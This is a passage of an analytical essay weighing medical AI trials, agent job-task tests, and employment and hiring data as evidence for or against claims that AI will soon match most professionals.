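This is strong evidence that AI can be better than generalists at choosing the next question and reaching a diagnosis. It is less clear how it would compare with specialists, who would probably do better than generalists on the hardest cases. A simulated patient answers whatever the doctor asks, while a real one may be frightened, forget a symptom or lie about drinking. Someone also has to examine and treat real patients. The study therefore doesn't show that MAI-DxO could replace an emergency doctor, or that patients would live longer if it advised their doctor.

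*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8%, and there were no more false alarms with AI. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer.

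Random assignment makes this much better evidence about practice than any simulation, because the two groups of women should differ only in how the clinic screened them. But the trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. A clinic could conclude that it can cut its reading time from 100 hours to 56, but not that AI can do all the reading or the rest of a radiologist's job, such as taking tissue samples or telling a patient that she has cancer.

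The AI therefore worked without a doctor only where no patient could come to harm. To show that it could replace a clinician, researchers would have to let it make decisions about real patients by itself and compare the results. They would first need good evidence that this was safe.

### From tasks to whole jobs

In February 2026 a staff member at Epoch AI tried something that most benchmark designers avoid, and gave AI agents three tasks from his own job. The attempts took 30 to 60 minutes each, and he judged the results by whether he would use them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes what happened and when he thought AI had an even chance of success:

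| Task | Result | Even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | it worked, but with wrong predictions and missing features | late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write an article from given data, with two rounds of comments | so many small errors that he preferred to start again | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy an article from Google Docs to two websites | one agent copied the text but invented the footnotes | mid-2028 |

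Copying an article is the easiest of the three tasks for a person, but the agents failed worst at it. These results are one person's opinion of three attempts, and the agents are now nearly a year old. Computer use in particular has improved a great deal since then. Still, few other tests include the tedious work of moving things between programs, which takes him about two hours for each article.

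He mainly argues that even good benchmarks are weak guides to jobs. Designers need tasks with clear limits so that they can score many attempts quickly, and AI does best at such tasks. By early 2026, AI had reached the level of experts on GDPval, but its effects on the economy remained small. He also expects his own job to change as AI improves. If AI writes better podcast questions than his colleagues do, he expects them to spend their time on follow-up questions, which no benchmark of question writing measures. Brand and Burnham similarly think that even if AI got perfect scores on these tests, professionals would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers already do.

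The small economic effect is the weaker part of this argument, because employers can take years to adopt a tool that already works. The point about shifting tasks is stronger, because workers move on to whatever AI can't yet do. Someone who defines a job as a fixed list of tasks will therefore expect it to disappear sooner than it will.

Mazeika and colleagues give the best reply. When calculating machines replaced human calculators, those workers could learn other skills that the machines couldn't. AI is different because it has general abilities. An AI that could do all of today's remote work, and hadn't just been trained for the test, could probably learn most of the new tasks too, which would leave workers few other jobs to move to.

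This is a good reply about an AI that meets the 2026–2027 claim, because such an AI would leave very few tasks that still need people. But it doesn't make today's scores better evidence that such an AI is near. GPT-5.5 scored near the top of GDPval but failed 15 out of 16 freelance projects, so its skill with documents had not carried over to most other digital work. Researchers could test the reply on kinds of work that the Remote Labor Index leaves out, such as tutoring and managing a team. If Mazeika and colleagues are right, a model that completes nearly all of the freelance projects should do well at those too.

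## What employment figures say about the claim

Most sceptics outside the AI industry argue from employment rather than from benchmarks or work samples. They reason that if AI were nearly as good as almost all workers, employers would be replacing expensive staff with cheap software, and office jobs would already be disappearing. Office jobs aren't disappearing, so they conclude that AI can't be nearly that good.

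American employment figures show little sign of widespread job loss, though hiring is weak. IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* puts unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and professional and business services gained 17,000 jobs that month. Overall, employers cut 6,000 jobs when economists had expected 90,000 new ones, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* adds that the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million in a year, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. But even if all of them had stayed in the labour force without finding work, unemployment would be only about 4.6%.

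Drawing a conclusion about AI's ability from employment figures also requires assuming that employers use AI soon after it becomes able to do the work. IO+'s *AI's real labor impact* (2026) describes a study by Anthropic that compared what AI could do with what people used it for. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory do 94% of the tasks, but people were using Claude for only 33%. The 94% is a theoretical rating, not a test result, so AI may be unable to do some of those tasks. Still, programmers took up AI early, and a gap this large even among them makes the assumption doubtful.

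### One to two years for the AI, one to five for the jobs

Amodei also expects AI's effects on employment to lag behind its capabilities. In January 2026 he wrote that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, but that AI more capable than everyone might arrive in only one to two. He attributed the difference to slow adoption, which he thought would "merely buy us time", and agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

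The prediction about jobs was then eight months old. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported in May 2025 his view that AI might "wipe out" half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030, and that unemployment might reach 10–20%. If the one to five years restart each time the prediction is repeated, the deadline has already moved to January 2031. "Disrupt" is also weaker than "wipe out", since a job can change completely and still exist.

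In May 2026 Amodei said that when AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and produce far more. A month later he suggested that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares these statements with the view of Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, who found no material effect of AI on unemployment and expected none by July 2027. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. That forecast and McCrory's could both come true only if employers take more than a few months to act on what AI can do.

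Someone who holds all of Amodei's views can explain any employment figure. Rising employment would fit the May statement, flat employment would fit slow adoption, and falling employment would fit the original warning. Employment figures therefore can't refute the 2026–2027 claim in the short run, but comparing AI's work with that of professionals on the same tasks still can. The prediction about jobs can also be proved wrong in May 2030, provided that nobody extends the deadline.

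Anyone who defends the claim this way can't also cite layoffs as evidence for it. *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail*, from the French site Clubic, reports that American companies announced 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and blamed AI for about 55,000 of them, or 4.5%. Sam Altman has acknowledged that some companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

### Call centres

If AI is replacing office workers, call centres should show it early, because much of their work is routine conversation. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no such fall in any earlier quarter from 2009 onward. The decline began in rich countries, as AI chatbots spread.

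Contact-centre employment is still growing in the Philippines, one of the industry's main locations. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that contact centres and related businesses there added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, a 3.7% increase that brought the total to 1.68 million.

Offshoring could explain part of this contrast. AI may encourage it, because better translation makes it easier to hire people abroad, as the economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026). Losses in rich countries are therefore hard to interpret. Goldman Sachs found American call-centre employment 39% below its historical trend, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*, but some of the missing jobs may now be in Manila. Revelio's worldwide figure is more useful, because moving a job from Ohio to Manila doesn't change the total. Offshoring alone can't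 explain the global decline, unless Revelio's data miss many workers in poorer countries.

The decline is small enough that it could have happened without AI replacing anyone outright. A study cited by The Straits Times found that support staff resolved 15% more problems an hour with AI assistance. If the number of problems stayed the same, employers would need 13% fewer staff (1 − 1/1.15), which is more than twice the actual decline. Figures from the AI company Cresta in ETV Bharat's *'Press 1 For A Human'* (2026) also suggest that people remain involved in most of the work. AI alone resolves 9% of support conversations, while people and AI together handle 76%.

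The Philippine employment figures may soon become harder to interpret because American politicians want to discourage offshoring. Clients may postpone expansion before any new rule takes effect, so a fall in employment in 2027 could be mistaken for an effect of AI when Congress had caused it.

### Two studies of young workers

The most influential study is Stanford's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month until June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do or speed up.

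After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (1 − 0.89/1.10). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. The gap came from less hiring rather than more departures, and experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

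*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey and did not find that AI had raised unemployment among recent graduates. It studied graduates of the same ages in June, July and August, when the new class looks for work. Their unemployment rate in summer 2026 was not unusually high compared with the previous four summers, and had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

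The two results conflict less than they appear to. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager counts as a loss in Stanford's exposed occupations, but not as unemployed. If AI began to reduce hiring in 2023, three of the four summers in Fairlie and Wu's baseline also already include some of the effect. A household survey includes few people in such a narrow group, so it could miss a modest increase in unemployment.

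Even the full Stanford shortfall would barely change national employment figures. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. The shortfall is therefore at most about 1% of all employment, and some of the people who would have held those jobs work elsewhere. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. That finding is compatible with a real effect on beginners.

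French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. But total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

After 2022, interest rates rose, and companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped hiring. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, name both as possible reasons why the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, when GPT-4 was a month old and hardly any company could have reorganised around it. Something other than AI must have started that decline, even if AI has since prolonged it.

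The economist David Deming suspects that remote work caused the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he points out that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT's release. The New York Fed found that companies are less willing to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, perhaps because beginners are hard to train from a distance.

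Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other ways. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25:

| Held constant | Gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
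| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which has continued to widen long after rates peaked. Over-hiring by technology companies doesn't explain it either, because the gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. Education makes the largest difference. When it is held constant, alone or with the other factors, the gap is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

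That result is hard to interpret because graduates tend to do the kind of work that language models are good at, so holding education constant may remove either a rival explanation or part of AI's own effect. The best evidence that AI is involved is that the losses are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, rather than to work through tasks with it. Interest rates and remote work don't predict that pattern. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people somewhat, but it could easily account for less than half of the gap.

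### Why employers are slow

Some obstacles would delay the adoption of even a perfect AI. In many professions, the law requires a licensed person to sign the work, whoever did it. An employer who relies on AI may also be liable for its mistakes, with no employee to share the blame. Much office work runs on old software that only the staff know how to use, so a company has to connect the AI to that software first. An AI better than almost all software engineers could do much of this integration itself, but the legal obstacles would remain.

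Other delays occur because AI isn't good enough. Arvind Narayanan compares work to a sandwich in which the filling (the core task) shrinks while the bun (checking and supervision) grows. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as an alternative to Goldman Sachs's view that the layoffs are merely late. McCrory similarly notes that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation on the US government's list, and that complex work still needs people to catch Claude's errors.

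Defenders of the 2026–2027 claim can fairly attribute flat employment to licensing laws and old software. But if an employer keeps ten people to check the AI's work because it makes mistakes that they would not, the continued need for those workers is evidence against the claim.

Employers may also wait for a recession before cutting jobs that AI can do. The share of Americans in routine jobs such as clerk and secretary fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't recover afterwards. Goldman expects growth of 2.4% and no recession in 2027, so AI could become capable of many jobs that year without many people losing them.

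### An AI that does 80% of an accountant's work

A hypothetical firm employs 100 accountants. They spend 80% of their time on tasks that AI can now do, such as entering figures and drafting tax returns, and the other 20% meeting clients and signing finished accounts, which only licensed accountants may do. It looks as if 20 accountants could now do the work of 100.

A firm can't cut staff in proportion to the work AI takes over if the remaining work comes all at once. Suppose it has 100 accountants, and meetings and signatures already take up 90% of their time in the month before the filing deadline. AI frees only 10% of their time that month, so the firm still needs 90 accountants. It has to keep them all year unless it can find licensed people who want to work for one month a year.

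Growing demand can save the same number of jobs. Suppose instead that the work is spread evenly over the year, and that a set of accounts takes two hours rather than ten. If lower prices bring in 4.5 times as much work, the firm again needs 90 accountants (100 × 4.5 ÷ 5). If the accountants must also check the AI's work, demand doesn't have to grow as much to keep those 90 jobs. In OpenAI's GDPval test, checking took about 27% as long as doing the task. At that rate, checking the eight hours of work the AI now does takes about 2.2 hours. Each set of accounts then takes about 4.2 hours, and 2.1 times as much work is enough to keep 90 accountants busy.

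Demand won't grow like this in every occupation. Many people who would like legal advice can't afford it, but lower prices won't make people file more tax returns. The forum post *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* argues that the number of calls to answer is also roughly fixed, which is a good reason to expect call centres to lose jobs before law firms do.

The example becomes less reassuring as AI does more of the job. If people don't need to check its work, demand must grow fivefold to keep everyone employed when AI does 80% of the job, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Employment could therefore stay flat for years while AI learns most of a job, then drop quickly when it learns the rest. Amodei expects AI companies to fix the remaining weaknesses quickly, because they collect examples of whatever their models do badly and train the next model on those examples.

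### How much flat employment should count

Flat employment is fairly good evidence that AI didn't pass the threshold long ago, but poor evidence about whether it did so recently. If some AI had passed it two years ago, today's employment figures would be perhaps a fifth as likely as if none had, so a 10% estimate that this had happened should drop to about 2%. If an AI had passed it only this autumn, the figures would look almost the same as if none had, so a 10% estimate should fall only to about 9%. These ratios are guesses, but direct tests of AI on office work are clearly more informative about recent models.

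The figures are even weaker evidence about the end of 2027. Employment in late 2026 reflects what managers decided after trying the models of 2025 and early 2026, and those decisions can't show how good the models of late 2027 will be.

The ages of the affected workers are more informative than total employment. AI that met the claim would compete with experienced professionals, but so far they are doing well. In the Stanford data, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two groups most exposed to AI has grown by about 10% since ChatGPT appeared. In South Korea, industries highly exposed to AI lost 268,000 workers aged 15 to 29 between June 2022 and June 2026 but gained 173,000 in their fifties, according to Bank of Korea figures reported by IBTimes UK.

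Hiring of experienced people in exposed occupations is therefore the figure to watch. If the claim is coming true, this hiring should fall before layoffs rise, because a company can shrink by not replacing people who leave. Stanford regularly publishes indicators from the ADP data that would show this by age and occupation. The share of support conversations that AI resolves alone should also climb well above 9%. Unemployment would probably rise last, and if employers wait for a recession to cut jobs, it might not rise until well after 2027.
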